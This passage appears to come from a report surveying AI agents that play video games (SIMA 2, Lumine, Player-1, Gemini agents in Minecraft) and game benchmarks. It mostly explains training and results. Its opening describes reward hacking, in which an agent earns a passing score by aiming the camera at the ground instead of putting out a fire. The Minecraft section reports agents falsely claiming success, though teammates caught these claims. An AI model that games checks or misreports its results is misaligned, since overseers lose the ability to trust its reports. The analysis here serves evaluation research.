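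Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose the reward model passes any video of the campfire task that ends with no flames in view. The agent could then pass by turning the camera towards the ground. This is easier than finding the right key and works every time, so training would strengthen it, and the scores would rise even though the fire was still burning.

Using Gemini in every role adds to the risk. If Gemini misidentifies a barrel as a rain collector, the task setter may generate the task "go to the rain collector", SIMA 2 may walk to the barrel, and the reward model may assign the maximum score. After that score, the task setter would move on to other skills.

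To reduce this risk, the SIMA Team collected a small set of attempts, had people pick the better attempt in each pair, and adjusted the reward model's rubric until the model's scores agreed with their preferences. This should catch a reward model that regularly prefers bad attempts to good ones.

But people can only correct mistakes that appear in the videos they compare. If an agent learns the camera trick in its fifth round of practice, people may have made their comparisons before any attempt used it. Preferences between pairs also don't establish how good an attempt must be to count as a success. People and the reward model could agree that one attempt is better than another even if both failed and both scored above 50. The paper doesn't report how often people and the reward model agreed after calibration.

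Another problem with the comparison to experienced players is that the rubric penalises unnecessary actions. A player who looks around the camp before putting out the fire may lose points, while SIMA 2 has trained specifically to earn a high score. Its higher average could therefore partly reflect fewer unnecessary actions.

The SIMA Team reports the practice results on the fixed tasks only as Gemini scores, although it could have used its existing screen checks for ASKA to check them without Gemini. Human ratings of attempts from before and after practice would also have helped. The shelter is better evidence of real learning, because an agent can't build one in ASKA just by getting high scores from a reward model.

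### Practice in games that keep score

Developers can avoid using a learned judge by building practice games that calculate the score from their internal state. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 small games covering aiming, combat, driving, navigation and crafting menus. The agent saw only the screen, while the game's code registered hits, checkpoints and crafted items. The researchers varied the games' colours, camera, layout and response to the controls to discourage the agent from memorising one version of a game.

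The agent first trained on 16.4 hours of human play from 172 games, to which a Gemini model had added reasoning. It then trained by reinforcement learning over 51,200 attempts in the practice games. Each attempt lasted at most 50 turns of 200 milliseconds, or about ten seconds.

Points mean different things in different games, so a game that awards three points for a crafted item could have more influence on training than one that awards a single point for a hit. Ouyang and colleagues corrected for this with the formula

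Ã = (A − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. The average μ and the variance σ² come from the same game, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. An action that was unusually good for its game therefore gets a similar weight whatever the game's scoring system.

The researchers tested the agents on 300 Minecraft tasks, with no reinforcement learning in Minecraft itself. The table shows success rates for the smaller of their two agents, which has 9 billion parameters.

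| Minecraft tasks | Base model | After human recordings | After practice as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 11.8% | 12.5% | 52.3% |
| Harvesting | 4.1% | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All | 9.2% | 10.5% | 38.3% |

Overall success more than tripled with practice, but nearly all of the gain came from combat. Seven of the 16 practice games involve aiming or fighting, and none involves mining or chopping. Success on 170 tasks in other games rose only from 13.1% to 15.9%. In tests based on the shooter Doom, the average score rose by more than half, but the score for combat on the move fell.

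Practising in more games helped. With the same total number of attempts, an agent that practised in all 16 games succeeded on 51.7% of a smaller set of Minecraft tasks, compared with 39.3% for one that practised in two.

### Games that generate their own demonstrations

Building practice games by hand takes a lot of work. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an AI coding agent to build them. Given a description of a skill, such as hitting moving targets, the agent wrote a game, a program that checks for success, and a scripted teacher that plays the game well. The teacher reads the exact position of every object but acts only through the keyboard and mouse. The Script2Play model then learned by behavioural cloning to produce the teacher's actions from the screen image and the instruction.

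A faulty success check would corrupt the training data, so each generated game had to pass automatic tests. Standing still, holding the forward key and pressing random keys all had to fail almost every time. The pipeline also used pairs of tasks in identical scenes, such as "shoot all red targets" and "shoot all blue targets". If a teacher that shot the blue targets passed the red task, the pipeline discarded the game. Researchers could similarly test a video-based reward model by pairing a video with the wrong instruction and seeing whether the model still passes it.

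Script2Play trained on 150 hours of scripted play, about 27 in Minecraft and 123 in 41 generated Roblox games. It completed 69.6% of the Minecraft tasks in the OpenHA benchmark. The best earlier agent with specialised game training completed 64.5%, having trained on roughly 22,000 hours of data. On five games built in an engine it had not trained on, Script2Play averaged 0.640 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best agent trained on human play averaged 0.361. Those five games pause while the model chooses its next action, which makes them easier than games that keep running.

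The variety of generated games probably mattered for this transfer. Liu and colleagues also trained an older base model on the scripted Minecraft play alone, and it averaged just 0.028 on the same five games.

### Whether agents still need human play

SIMA 2 first learns from human demonstrations, then from its own practice. The announcement, *SIMA 2*, describes this later learning in new games as taking place "without additional human-generated data". People also supplied the preferences used to calibrate the reward model.

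Player-1 shows how much starting from human play can matter. When Ouyang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the base model without first training it on 16.4 hours of human play, it reached only 16.7% on the smaller set of Minecraft tasks. With that training first, it reached 51.7%. Training on human play alone gave 17.7%, so neither method helped much without the other. Longer reinforcement learning might have narrowed the difference, although the agent without human play was no longer improving much.

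Script2Play is the best evidence that agents can learn without recordings of human play. Liu and colleagues trained the same model on 8.7 hours of either human or scripted Minecraft play, covering the same tasks. On tasks outside the training set, the model trained on scripted play scored 9.7 to 18.3 percentage points higher, depending on the stage of training. One likely reason is that every scripted recording shows a successful attempt at exactly the stated task, whereas human players wander and pause. On menu tasks, however, a model trained on 40 hours of human play did better.

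Scripted teachers remove the need to record people, but researchers must still decide which skills to teach. When Liu and colleagues left shooting games out of the training mixture, the agent scored zero in a shooting game. Adding a skill could also hurt performance, as when agents trained on obstacle courses tended to keep running forward in a survival game and fell off sooner. Scripted teachers also need access to a game's internal state, which most commercial games don't provide.

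In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a set of tests built on Game Boy games, agents can play freely during training but receive no demonstrations, example tasks, documentation or game-specific rewards. Script2Play's method wouldn't qualify because it depends on a teacher that already knows how to play.

General-purpose models may also reduce the need for specialised play data. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, which lists no specialised gameplay training for Gemini 4 Argon, the model completed 82.7% of the OpenHA tasks, well ahead of Script2Play. Its general training may have included gameplay that Google hasn't disclosed. A model of that size may also respond too slowly for a real-time game, whereas Script2Play has only 4 billion parameters and skips written reasoning to save time.

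## From ten-second tasks to complete games

Finishing a large commercial game involves hundreds or thousands of small tasks like those in the SIMA tests, but an agent's success rate on such tasks doesn't determine whether it will reach the end. Two agents that both score 65% could fare very differently over ten hours of play, depending on whether they notice their mistakes, remember what they have done and choose sensible next steps.

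### How errors compound

In the simplest model, a long task is a chain of n steps. The agent completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ends the attempt, so the chance of finishing is pⁿ. At SIMA 2's average success rate of 65%, the chance of finishing ten steps would be 0.65¹⁰, or 1.3%. Human players, at 71%, would finish 3.3% of the time.

In this model, a small gap in single-step success rates has a larger effect on longer tasks. The human players are 1.1 times as likely as SIMA 2 to complete one step but 2.4 times as likely to complete ten. An agent would need to succeed at 93% of single steps to finish a ten-step task half the time, and at 99.3% to finish a hundred-step task half the time.

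The model is clearly wrong about people, though. By its math, a player who succeeds at 71% of steps would complete 100 in a row less than once in 700 trillion attempts, yet people who score 71% on the SIMA tests regularly finish games.

### What changes when a player can retry

A player who falls off a ledge can usually climb back up and jump again if they notice the fall, so it is wrong to assume that one failure ends the attempt.

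The model can allow for this. Suppose the player notices a failed step with probability d and tries again, while an unnoticed failure ruins the rest of the game. Each try ends in success, an unnoticed failure or another try, so the chance of eventually completing the step is

q = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

and the chance of completing ten steps is q¹⁰.

| Share of failures noticed (d) | Ten steps at 65% per try | Ten steps at 71% per try |
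|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 9% | 16% |
| 80% | 36% | 46% |
| 95% | 77% | 82% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

An agent that succeeds on 65% of tries and notices 80% of its failures is more than twice as likely to finish a ten-task game as a player who succeeds on 71% and notices half. If both notice every failure, both always finish, but the agent needs 15.4 tries on average, compared with 14.1 for the player.

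Retrying doesn't help an agent that fails at the same step every time, and some mistakes are permanent, such as selling an item that the player needs later. Most commercial games make such mistakes less likely by returning a dead character to a recent checkpoint and preventing players from throwing away anything essential to the story.

Both versions of the model also rely on someone else to choose the steps. In the SIMA tests, the agent follows instructions for what to do next, but a person playing alone has to work that out.

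*Lumine* (2025), a paper from ByteDance's Seed research group, shows how much worse an agent can do on long tasks than on short ones. The group trained several versions of an agent to play Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game. One version followed instructions but wrote no reasoning and saw only the current frame. It succeeded at more than 80% of simple tasks in every category tested, most of which take about ten seconds. When the researchers told it to complete the main storyline mission, it succeeded in 1 of 15 attempts at parts of that mission. Agents of this kind were often distracted by enemies or puzzles, lost track of the main objective and wandered.

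### Fast reactions and long memory

An agent in a running game has to respond within a fraction of a second, and every frame it remembers adds to what it has to process. Lumine converts each frame into about 1,200 tokens, the units of input a language model processes. At five frames a second, an hour of play comes to more than 21 million tokens. Lumine therefore keeps at most the last 20 frames, which cover four seconds.

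Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that an agent needs memory to act nearly optimally across several environments when places that look the same require incompatible actions. Suppose two forests contain identical crossroads, with the camp to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that reliably finds the camp in both must arrive at the crossroads with different memories, because it can't tell from the screen which way to turn.

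Yamin and colleagues also show that if an agent's memory is good enough to estimate how well several related goals would turn out, it contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions. The theorem proves that memory is necessary but gives no method for building one fast enough for a game.

Even quick actions benefit from a little memory. Lumine receives game frames about 200 milliseconds late. A version without memory would move the mouse towards a button, receive a frame from before the movement, and move the mouse again as if the cursor hadn't moved, so it often overshot. Versions that received their own recent actions as input had much less trouble.

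Simply keeping more frames doesn't solve the problem, however. On the short tasks in *Lumine*, success was highest with 10 frames of history and fell with more. The researchers suspect their training data. They had removed most of the moments when players did nothing, and the remaining clips were typically shorter than 20 frames. These clips last only a few seconds, so an agent can't learn from them how to use a memory of several minutes.

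### A slow planner and a fast controller

Dividing the work between two models can combine quick reactions with long memory. For example, Gemini Pro sends instructions to SIMA 2 and keeps a written summary of the game, so SIMA 2 can work with only the recent events in its short context window.

In an invented example, the pair has been playing a survival game for an hour. Gemini Pro might summarize that hour in a few dozen words: the camp is by the lake, the axe is broken and there is flint on the northern beach. The video would take millions of tokens. Gemini Pro can also be slow, because the plan to fetch flint stays the same for minutes at a time.

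A summary omits details that seemed unimportant when it was written. If Gemini Pro leaves out a locked door that the avatar passed in the first ten minutes, the pair will have no record of where to use a key it finds an hour later. The controller also keeps following its last instruction until a new one arrives, so SIMA 2 has to react sensibly without help if a monster appears during the trip to the beach.

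*Lumine* also points out that two such models are hard to train together, because changing the planner changes the kinds of instructions the controller receives, and changing the controller changes the results of the planner's old instructions. A single model that reasons before every action is too slow for a real-time game. ByteDance therefore used a single model that reasons only occasionally.

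### Lumine in Genshin Impact

ByteDance's paper on Lumine is dated 13 November 2025, the day Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2. Lumine has 7 billion parameters and is based on Qwen2-VL, an open-weight vision-language model. Every 200 milliseconds, it receives a frame and outputs one mouse movement and six consecutive sets of key presses, each lasting 33 milliseconds. A single output might turn the camera right, dash towards a treasure chest, slow down and press the key that opens it.

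When the situation changes or a task is complete, Lumine first writes a thought about what has happened and what to do next. In the training examples, these thoughts average about 37 tokens, or a sentence or two. Each new thought replaces the previous one and clears the stored frames. Lumine's only long-term memory is its latest thought, so it loses anything it doesn't carry over into the next one.

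The agent was trained in three stages. It learned basic control from 1,731 hours of human play without instructions, then how to follow instructions from 200 hours of labelled play. The last stage used 15 hours of play from the first act of the main story, with annotators' written reconstructions of the reasoning behind the players' actions. The reasoning in SIMA 2's bridge data is also reconstructed.

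To test Lumine on a longer task, the researchers split the first act into five parts and ran each part three times with each of four versions of the agent. Comparing the versions can show the effects of memory and reasoning separately.

| Remembers recent frames and actions | Writes reasoning | Parts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 of 15 |
| No | Yes | 8 of 15 |
| Yes | No | 10 of 15 |
| Yes | Yes | 14 of 15 |

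Memory and reasoning each made a large difference, and the best version had both. If success on one part didn't affect the next, an agent that completes 10 of 15 parts (67%) would finish the whole act about 13% of the time, and one that completes 14 of 15 (93%) would finish it about 71% of the time. These estimates are rough because there were so few attempts, but they show why the gain on individual parts matters more in a long mission than it looks.

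The full version of Lumine completed the whole act in 56 minutes. New players took 78 minutes on average, and experienced players, who had played the same part of the story at least once in the previous week, took 53. The experienced players are the fairer comparison because the agent's reasoning data came from 27 recordings of people playing this act.

Lumine wrote 593 thoughts during the mission, and the researchers judged 8.8% of them (about 52) to be wrong. An agent with this error rate would have had almost no chance of finishing if every wrong thought were fatal. The most common mistake was describing something that wasn't on the screen or misjudging the character's condition, followed by treating a task as complete too early. The second kind is more dangerous on a long mission, because an agent that treats a task as complete is unlikely to retry it.

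Lumine failed once in 15 attempts, after falling off a platform on the way to a building in the city of Mondstadt. The game could have shown it the way back, but the agent didn't write the thought that would have led it to call up this guidance, and it roamed the streets until time ran out. The researchers had tried to prevent this by forcing the agent to write a new thought after more than 100 steps (about 20 seconds) without one.

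This failure also suggests how an agent with so little memory can follow an hour-long story. Genshin Impact tracks the current quest and marks the next destination on the screen, so the game stores much of what the agent would otherwise have to remember.

The second and third acts, which usually take people about four hours, were a harder test. Lumine's training included ordinary recordings of these acts but no written reasoning for them. According to the paper, it performed comparably. It also travelled to Liyue, a region absent from its training, and completed an opening mission of about an hour.

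Lumine then played two other games without further training. It completed 100 minutes of missions in Wuthering Waves and the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours. Wuthering Waves is an open-world action game with a structure very similar to Genshin Impact's, and Honkai: Star Rail comes from Genshin Impact's developer. These results are good evidence that the ability to play for hours can carry over between related games. They are weaker evidence that it would carry over to a game such as Minecraft, which has no story missions to follow.

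### Lumine 2 and complete commercial games

Lumine 2 followed about a year later, from a team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, reports that the team built it on Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and slightly larger open model.

The new agent remembers the last 24 seconds of play in detail, six times as much as its predecessor. It also keeps a longer record of several minutes, which according to Faisal holds its earlier reasoning. An agent with this design can lose sight of an enemy for 20 seconds and still have the frames that show where the enemy was, and it can check what it was trying to do before the fight began.

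Keeping both memories up to date in real time was a substantial engineering problem, which the team solved with an inference method called Sliding-And-Sawtooth Hybrid. The name suggests that one part of the memory moves along steadily with the game, while another grows for a time and is then cut back. Lumine 2 runs on a single consumer graphics card that also runs the game, whereas the first Lumine needed four data-centre processors.

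The training data also grew, from 1,731 hours of basic play in one game to over 10,000 hours in 134 games. That averages about 75 hours per game, although the hours may be spread very unevenly.

Lumine 2 finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and the main story of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours. Zou describes it as the first agent to complete the entire main storyline of a modern big-budget game. In World of Warcraft, it raised a character to level 31 in 21 hours.

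Faisal cites an average human completion time of 27.3 hours for *Cyberpunk 2077* from HowLongToBeat, a site where players report their times, while OperoGames' page for the game lists 33 hours. The agent was therefore 13% or 28% faster than a typical player, depending on the source. This doesn't show that it plays better, because many people stop to explore, listen to conversations or take on side jobs. An agent could also die far more often than a person and still finish sooner by going straight from one objective to the next.

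Lumine 2's time in Genshin Impact shows how much such figures depend on starting conditions. The agent took 14.3 hours to complete the Mondstadt storyline, which *Lumine* describes as five hours long. But Lumine 2 started from a new account, while the first agent's tests gave its characters a typical player's progress for each stage. A new player must raise the account's rank to unlock the later acts, which probably accounts for much of the extra time.

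The agent's reliability is also unclear. Faisal notes that the published material gives no success rates for individual games and no counts of retries. One completed playthrough shows that the agent can finish the game, but not how often it would succeed or how often it had to reload a saved position.

Cyberpunk 2077 was almost certainly among the training games, since Zou singles out its expansion, Phantom Liberty, as unseen by the agent. Lumine 2 also completed the expansion's main story. Phantom Liberty has its own plot, characters and city district, so the agent couldn't have been repeating a recorded route. But the controls, menus and fighting were the same as in the main game, so this tested the agent on new tasks in a familiar game.

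The games that were completely absent from training are a harder test. According to Faisal, 14 of the 35 games in the evaluation were of this kind, including Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero, and Lumine 2 made hours of progress in each of these 14. This result is considerably weaker than a completed story, because "hours of progress" could describe an agent that was still advancing when the test ended or one that got permanently stuck in the fourth hour.

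### Why memory has become the bottleneck

Zou names memory and in-context learning, rather than low-level control, as Lumine 2's main limitation. In-context learning means using information that comes up during play without changing the neural network. A player does something similar when they discover that a certain enemy is vulnerable to fire and use fire against the next one.

ByteDance researchers sorted the first Lumine's failures on short tasks and found that nearly half came from misunderstanding what was on the screen, while low-level control caused the fewest.

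Several cases in *Lumine* also show that an agent with good enough control can still lack a lot. The paper compares how the version without memory handles the same tasks with a general instruction and with a more detailed one.

| Task | Extra information in the detailed instruction | Success with general instruction | Success with detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect iron ore | Hit the ore, then pick up the pieces | 40% | 100% |
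| Collect an item floating in the air | Climb the stone pillar on the right first | 20% | 100% |
| Open a chest behind a wind barrier | Collect a nearby object to create an air current | 40% | 80% |
| Collect an item floating on water | Switch to a character who can freeze the water | 0% | 20% |

On the first two tasks, the agent could make all the necessary movements but often failed to choose the right ones. Each percentage probably comes from five attempts, so the exact values mean little, but the results improved every time. The last task remained difficult even with good advice, so the agent's control still mattered there.

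A person who works out how to mine iron remembers it for the rest of the game. An agent can do the same only if the discovery stays in its memory, and Lumine 2's longer record covers only minutes. A ten-minute record would hold about 0.7% of the Cyberpunk 2077 playthrough, so the agent could learn how a new device works in the second hour and have to learn it again in the third.

Story games hide much of this weakness because their quest logs, maps and markers show the player what to do next. An agent that depends on these aids would have more trouble in a game where players have to keep their own notes.

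### Four Gemini agents in Minecraft

The Gemini 4 Argon agents that defeated Minecraft's Ender Dragon in October 2026 had the opposite strengths. They had extensive written memory and could set their own goals, but software handled most of the seeing and moving.

Faldor and colleagues started the four agents in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. The agents' only instructions about the game were one paragraph that stated the goal and left them to divide the work. The researchers gave them no plan and no human-written tools for playing Minecraft beyond the standard Mineflayer library, and did not intervene during the run.

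Reaching the dragon requires many steps that depend on one another. The players need iron tools and a portal to a dangerous second dimension, the Nether, where they collect materials for twelve Eyes of Ender. These eyes lead to an underground stronghold and activate the portal to the dragon. The team had a working Nether portal in under two hours, but bringing one of the materials back from the Nether took more than six. The team lit the final portal after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

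Under the independent-steps model, the run should have failed within minutes. About 22% of the 2,783 programs ended in an error, and players died 605 times, or once every 11 minutes per player. The agents recovered from these failures because dead players come back to life and because the agents were good at noticing what had gone wrong. When one agent drowned while carrying all twelve eyes, two agents sent the exact location to a teammate, who collected the eyes two and a half minutes before they would have disappeared.

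The agents also caught false reports of success. One agent's program announced an achievement without checking that it had happened, and the agent withdrew the claim two minutes later. One second after burning to death, another agent reported returning with valuable items, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

Written notes allowed the team to learn during the run, although the model's weights never changed. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function and explained how to avoid it. All four agents later used a short piece of code with the fix, which appeared in 655 of their programs and was still in use long after the warning. Lumine 2 seems to lack this kind of learning.

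The agents didn't always find the cause of a failure they had noticed. The fight with the dragon lasted nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed the players 69 times. No agent pointed out until about 21 hours into the run that ten crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. Guides to this fight routinely mention the crystals, and Gemini 4 Argon's training covered a great deal about Minecraft. The team then took almost five hours to destroy all the crystals, climbing columns of dirt to reach them, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

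The team of four agents finished Minecraft's main story in less time than the median human player, but used more player-hours. HowLongToBeat gives a human median of 45 hours. The agents took about 27 hours, or 109 player-hours in total, more than twice that median. The fastest human run in a random world took less than seven minutes.

Faldor and colleagues report a single run, so the setup's success rate is unknown. But it was the first run they launched, not the best of many. They also mention two other projects that defeated the dragon shortly before. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played on Normal difficulty with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. The other used a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty. Together, the three results make it unlikely that the October victory was just luck.

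### Code compared with pixels and keys

The agents still had to decide what to do and in what order, but Mineflayer handled much of what makes Minecraft difficult for an agent like SIMA 2. The table compares the two kinds of control on the task of getting iron.

| Part of the task | Through Mineflayer | From the screen with keyboard and mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that iron is needed | The agent decides | The agent decides |
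| Find iron ore | A program looks up nearby ore, even behind solid rock | The agent recognises visible ore or digs until it finds some |
| Get there | A pathfinding plugin plans the route and walks it | The agent steers around obstacles and watches for drops |
| Mine it | One command digs the block | The agent aims and holds the mouse button until the block breaks |
| Check the result | The program returns the inventory as text | The agent reads a small picture and number on the screen |

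The number of decisions differs just as much. The four agents called the Gemini model roughly 24,000 times in total, about once every 16 seconds per player. An agent that chooses an action every 200 milliseconds, as Lumine 2 does, would make about 490,000 choices in the same 27 hours. Most of those choices would be trivial, such as continuing to walk forward, but any of them could take the agent off course.

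Code also lets agents measure more precisely than players can from the screen. To find the stronghold, one agent threw two Eyes of Ender from different places, recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two flight paths would cross. The calculated point was 43 metres from the portal room and 1.3 kilometres from the team's village. Human players use the same method, but they usually have to judge the direction by sight.

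Playing through programs also has drawbacks. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time and spent the rest waiting for the agent to read results, reason and write more code. Minecraft keeps running during these waits, and a character standing still near monsters is an easy target, which may help explain the number of deaths. A fast screen-based controller could at least have moved the character back while a slower model was reasoning.

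Lumine 2 can see and act for a whole day of play, but in the games it completed, a written story supplied the next objective. The Gemini agents in Minecraft worked out their own route through a game that gives little direction, but they received their surroundings as data. A stronger test would require both abilities, by having an agent start in a new world and defeat the Ender Dragon using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Faldor and colleagues write that playing this way "remains much harder".

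## Tests across many games by other research groups

Google DeepMind's test suite, the source of SIMA 2's 65%, is private, so other researchers can't run their agents on it. Since October 2025, several groups have released benchmarks (test sets that others can run) or described agents trained on many games. Their results range from no better than guessing to better than a practised human player. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests.

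### Agents trained on many games

ByteDance's Seed group, which also built the first Lumine, presented an agent called Game-TARS in October 2025. Its basic actions are moving the mouse, clicking and pressing keys. These actions work in Minecraft, a web browser or a desktop program, so the group could train one model on over 20,000 hours of gameplay together with recordings of ordinary software use. According to *Game-TARS* (2025), adding data from other games raised the agent's success rate on Minecraft tasks from 42% to 65%. Adding images, text and non-game tasks raised it to 72%. As with SIMA 1, the amount of data grew along with its variety, so either could explain the improvement.

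Game-TARS also learned from reasoning that players spoke aloud during play. SIMA 2's bridge data, by contrast, contains reasoning that Gemini Pro wrote afterwards.

Recordings of play are very repetitive. In over 90% of time steps, the player simply continues the previous action, so a model can predict most steps correctly by copying the last one. To discourage this, the ByteDance researchers gave each step the training weight

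ω = γᵏ⁻¹

where k is the number of steps in a row with the same action, including the current one, and γ is 1/2. If a player holds the forward key for four steps, the steps count for 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With this weighting, the model's accuracy on steps where the action changes rose from 12% to 39%. Its overall accuracy fell from 59% to 47%, yet it played better, which is another sign that predicting human actions is a poor measure of playing ability.

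The main test used more than 800 Minecraft tasks set in starting worlds that the agent had not seen. Game-TARS completed 72.0% of tasks that involve moving around and handling objects (the best earlier agents scored 42.1%), 55.4% of menu tasks (up from 36.7%) and 66.1% of combat tasks (up from 31.9%). Game-TARS had trained on a lot of Minecraft play, so these scores, like SIMA 2's 65%, measure performance in familiar games.

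The group tested Game-TARS on four unfamiliar browser games, pausing them while the model computed. The agent came close to human newcomers in most of the games and beat them in two. But the paper compares the agent's best result from at least five runs with the best result from at least four people. An agent with a one-in-five chance of clearing a level would clear it at least once in five runs about 67% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show how reliably Game-TARS achieves its results.

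NitroGen, which a team led by NVIDIA researchers released in December 2025, learned from a much wider range of games. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected online videos in which players display a picture of their gamepad with the pressed buttons lit up. A separate model identified the pressed buttons from this picture, with about 96% accuracy per frame. The researchers could therefore gather 40,000 hours of labelled play from over 1,000 games without paying anyone to record it. They covered the gamepad picture during training so that NitroGen couldn't copy the button presses from it.

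NitroGen has 500 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the first Lumine. It takes a single frame as input and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions. It can't follow instructions or plan. The researchers tested it on 30 tasks in ten commercial games, pausing the game while the model computed its actions, and had people judge the results. They chose tasks where the opening scene makes the goal fairly obvious, such as a boss fight. The paper gives no human success rate.

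Its best-known result is an improvement of "up to 52%" on unseen games. To measure this, Magne and colleagues left a game out of NitroGen's original training, then trained the agent further on a limited amount of play from that game. They compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same play. The 52% is the relative difference between their success rates, so the gain in percentage points depends on the from-scratch network's rate. The from-scratch rates below are hypothetical.

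| Success rate when trained from scratch | Success rate after a 52% relative gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% | 5.2 points |
| 40% | 60.8% | 20.8 points |
| 60% | 91.2% | 31.2 points |

The 52% gain also applies only to combat tasks in one 3D action role-playing game, after additional training on 30 hours of play. In the same game, the relative gain was 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks that depend on the game's particular rules. SIMA 1 showed a similar pattern, in which skills common to many games carried over well but game-specific skills didn't. Unlike SIMA 2 in ASKA, NitroGen had trained on the new game before this test. The result shows that broad experience makes later training more effective, not that NitroGen can play a new game 52% better than other agents on its first attempt.

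### General-purpose models in small games

Benchmark results for general-purpose models were much less favourable in early 2026. In *GameWorld*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including Pac-Man, Flappy Bird, Wordle and a Minecraft clone. Some models controlled the keyboard and mouse directly, others chose named actions such as "jump" that software converted into key presses, and several were tested both ways. The models saw only the screen, while a program read each game's internal state to check whether they had succeeded.

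The games paused while the models reasoned, so slow models were not at a disadvantage. Each attempt allowed 100 actions, typically lasting 200 to 500 milliseconds each, or roughly 20 to 50 seconds of play. The best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 21.2% of the tasks. A person who had never seen the games completed 55.3% with the same number of actions, and one who had studied the rules and practised completed 77.1%. Only one person was tested at each level, so the human scores are rough reference points.

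The agents often made partial progress. Gemini 3 Flash's average progress toward each goal was 41.9%, about twice its success rate. One attempt in the Minecraft clone counted as a failure even though the agent had collected 90% of the required resources before it ran out of actions.

By November 2026, the finding that the best agents fall far below a novice was out of date. In *AutoPILOT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on GameWorld with two harnesses. A harness is the software that determines what a model sees and remembers and how its output becomes actions. The existing VISTA harness lets the model look back at earlier frames and sends at most one action per response. The new AutoPILOT harness also lets the model write a list of actions or a short program that keeps playing while the model waits.

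| Player | GameWorld success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, paused | 21.2% |
| Human novice | 55.3% |
| Human expert | 77.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with VISTA, paused | 84.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with VISTA, real time | 42.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with AutoPILOT, paused | 82.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with AutoPILOT, real time | 80.0% |

When the game pauses while the model chooses its next action, GPT-6.1 Sol now completes more tasks than the practised player did. The best score with pauses quadrupled within about seven months, a larger improvement than the one from SIMA 1 to SIMA 2.

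With VISTA, the model's success rate halved when the game kept running while the model responded. In a related set of tests, GPT-6.1 Sol typically took about six seconds to respond, so projectiles had usually landed before it tried to dodge them. A program written through AutoPILOT can react in about 0.4 seconds. In one spaceship game, the model lost three times, then wrote a program that found its ship and nearby bullets by their colours, moved away from the bullets and kept firing. The program won the game within 90 seconds of the start.

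These programs work from the screen, unlike the Mineflayer programs that the Gemini agents used to beat Minecraft. But finding a blue ship among red bullets is far easier than finding a deer in a Valheim forest, so the method may not carry over to games with realistic 3D graphics. The programs can also send many more actions than the 100 that the human players had, so VISTA's 84.1% is the fairer score to compare with the human players' score.

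PlaySuite, a benchmark from October 2026, covers far more games (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026, *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*). It contains 5,734 games by independent developers, most of them from the website itch.io. Few of these games have well-known guides that a model could have memorised. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models using keyboard and mouse controls, and again paused the games while the models computed. They didn't test people.

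Since the games have no common scoring system, another AI model watched a video of each attempt and rated the player's progress on a scale from "none" to "completed". An attempt counted as at least "partial" progress if the player reached a new area or level or increased the score. The best model on this measure made at least partial progress in only 19.5% of its attempts at itch.io games and 37.0% of those at the 104 games from PyWeek, a game-making contest.

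The AI judge's ratings were within one level of a human's 90.4% of the time, while two humans' ratings were that close to each other 93.0% of the time. But one level can be the difference between "minimal" and "partial" progress, so the exact percentages are less certain than the sample size suggests.

The models' slow pace, usually one action every three seconds, explains little of their failure. Acting about nine times as often on the PyWeek games raised the average rating only from 0.86 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 4. More memory did not reliably help either. When the researchers gave the models their last three interactions, nine of the 14 did worse on the itch.io games. Common problems included misreading the screen, clicking in the wrong place and repeating an action that had no effect. One model kept pressing "D" to move although the instructions specified the arrow keys.

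PlaySuite's low scores come from fairly small models. The largest has 30 billion parameters, and Varghese and colleagues excluded proprietary systems such as SIMA 2. The strongest models would probably do much better. Zhao and colleagues tested six models on another 120 browser games, which they paused in the same way. With the AutoPILOT harness, GPT-6.1 Sol won 73.1% of attempts and the weakest model won 26.7%. The weakest model won 1.7% with the VISTA harness, so the harness can matter as much as the model.

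PlaySuite is also large enough to test how reliable smaller benchmarks are. Random samples of 50 itch.io games put the models in roughly the right order, but the best model came first in only 49% of them. GameWorld's 34 games are easily enough to separate 21% from 84%, but differences of a point or two between its leading agents are weak evidence of which is better.

### Questions about big-budget games

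Small games are easy to run, but they look and play quite differently from titles such as Cyberpunk 2077 or Elden Ring. In *GameHorizon Suite*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested models on big-budget games without having the models play. The researchers recorded 5,000 hours of play by 100 experienced players in 21 games, including these two, and turned the recordings into four-option multiple-choice questions.

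The main test, published in September 2026, has three parts with 1,000 questions each. In the first, a model sees frames from a recording and a short instruction, such as to reload, and picks the sequence of actions the player performed. In the second, it picks the right order of steps for a goal that takes one or two minutes. In the third, it picks the combination of strategy, goals, steps and actions that matches the recording.

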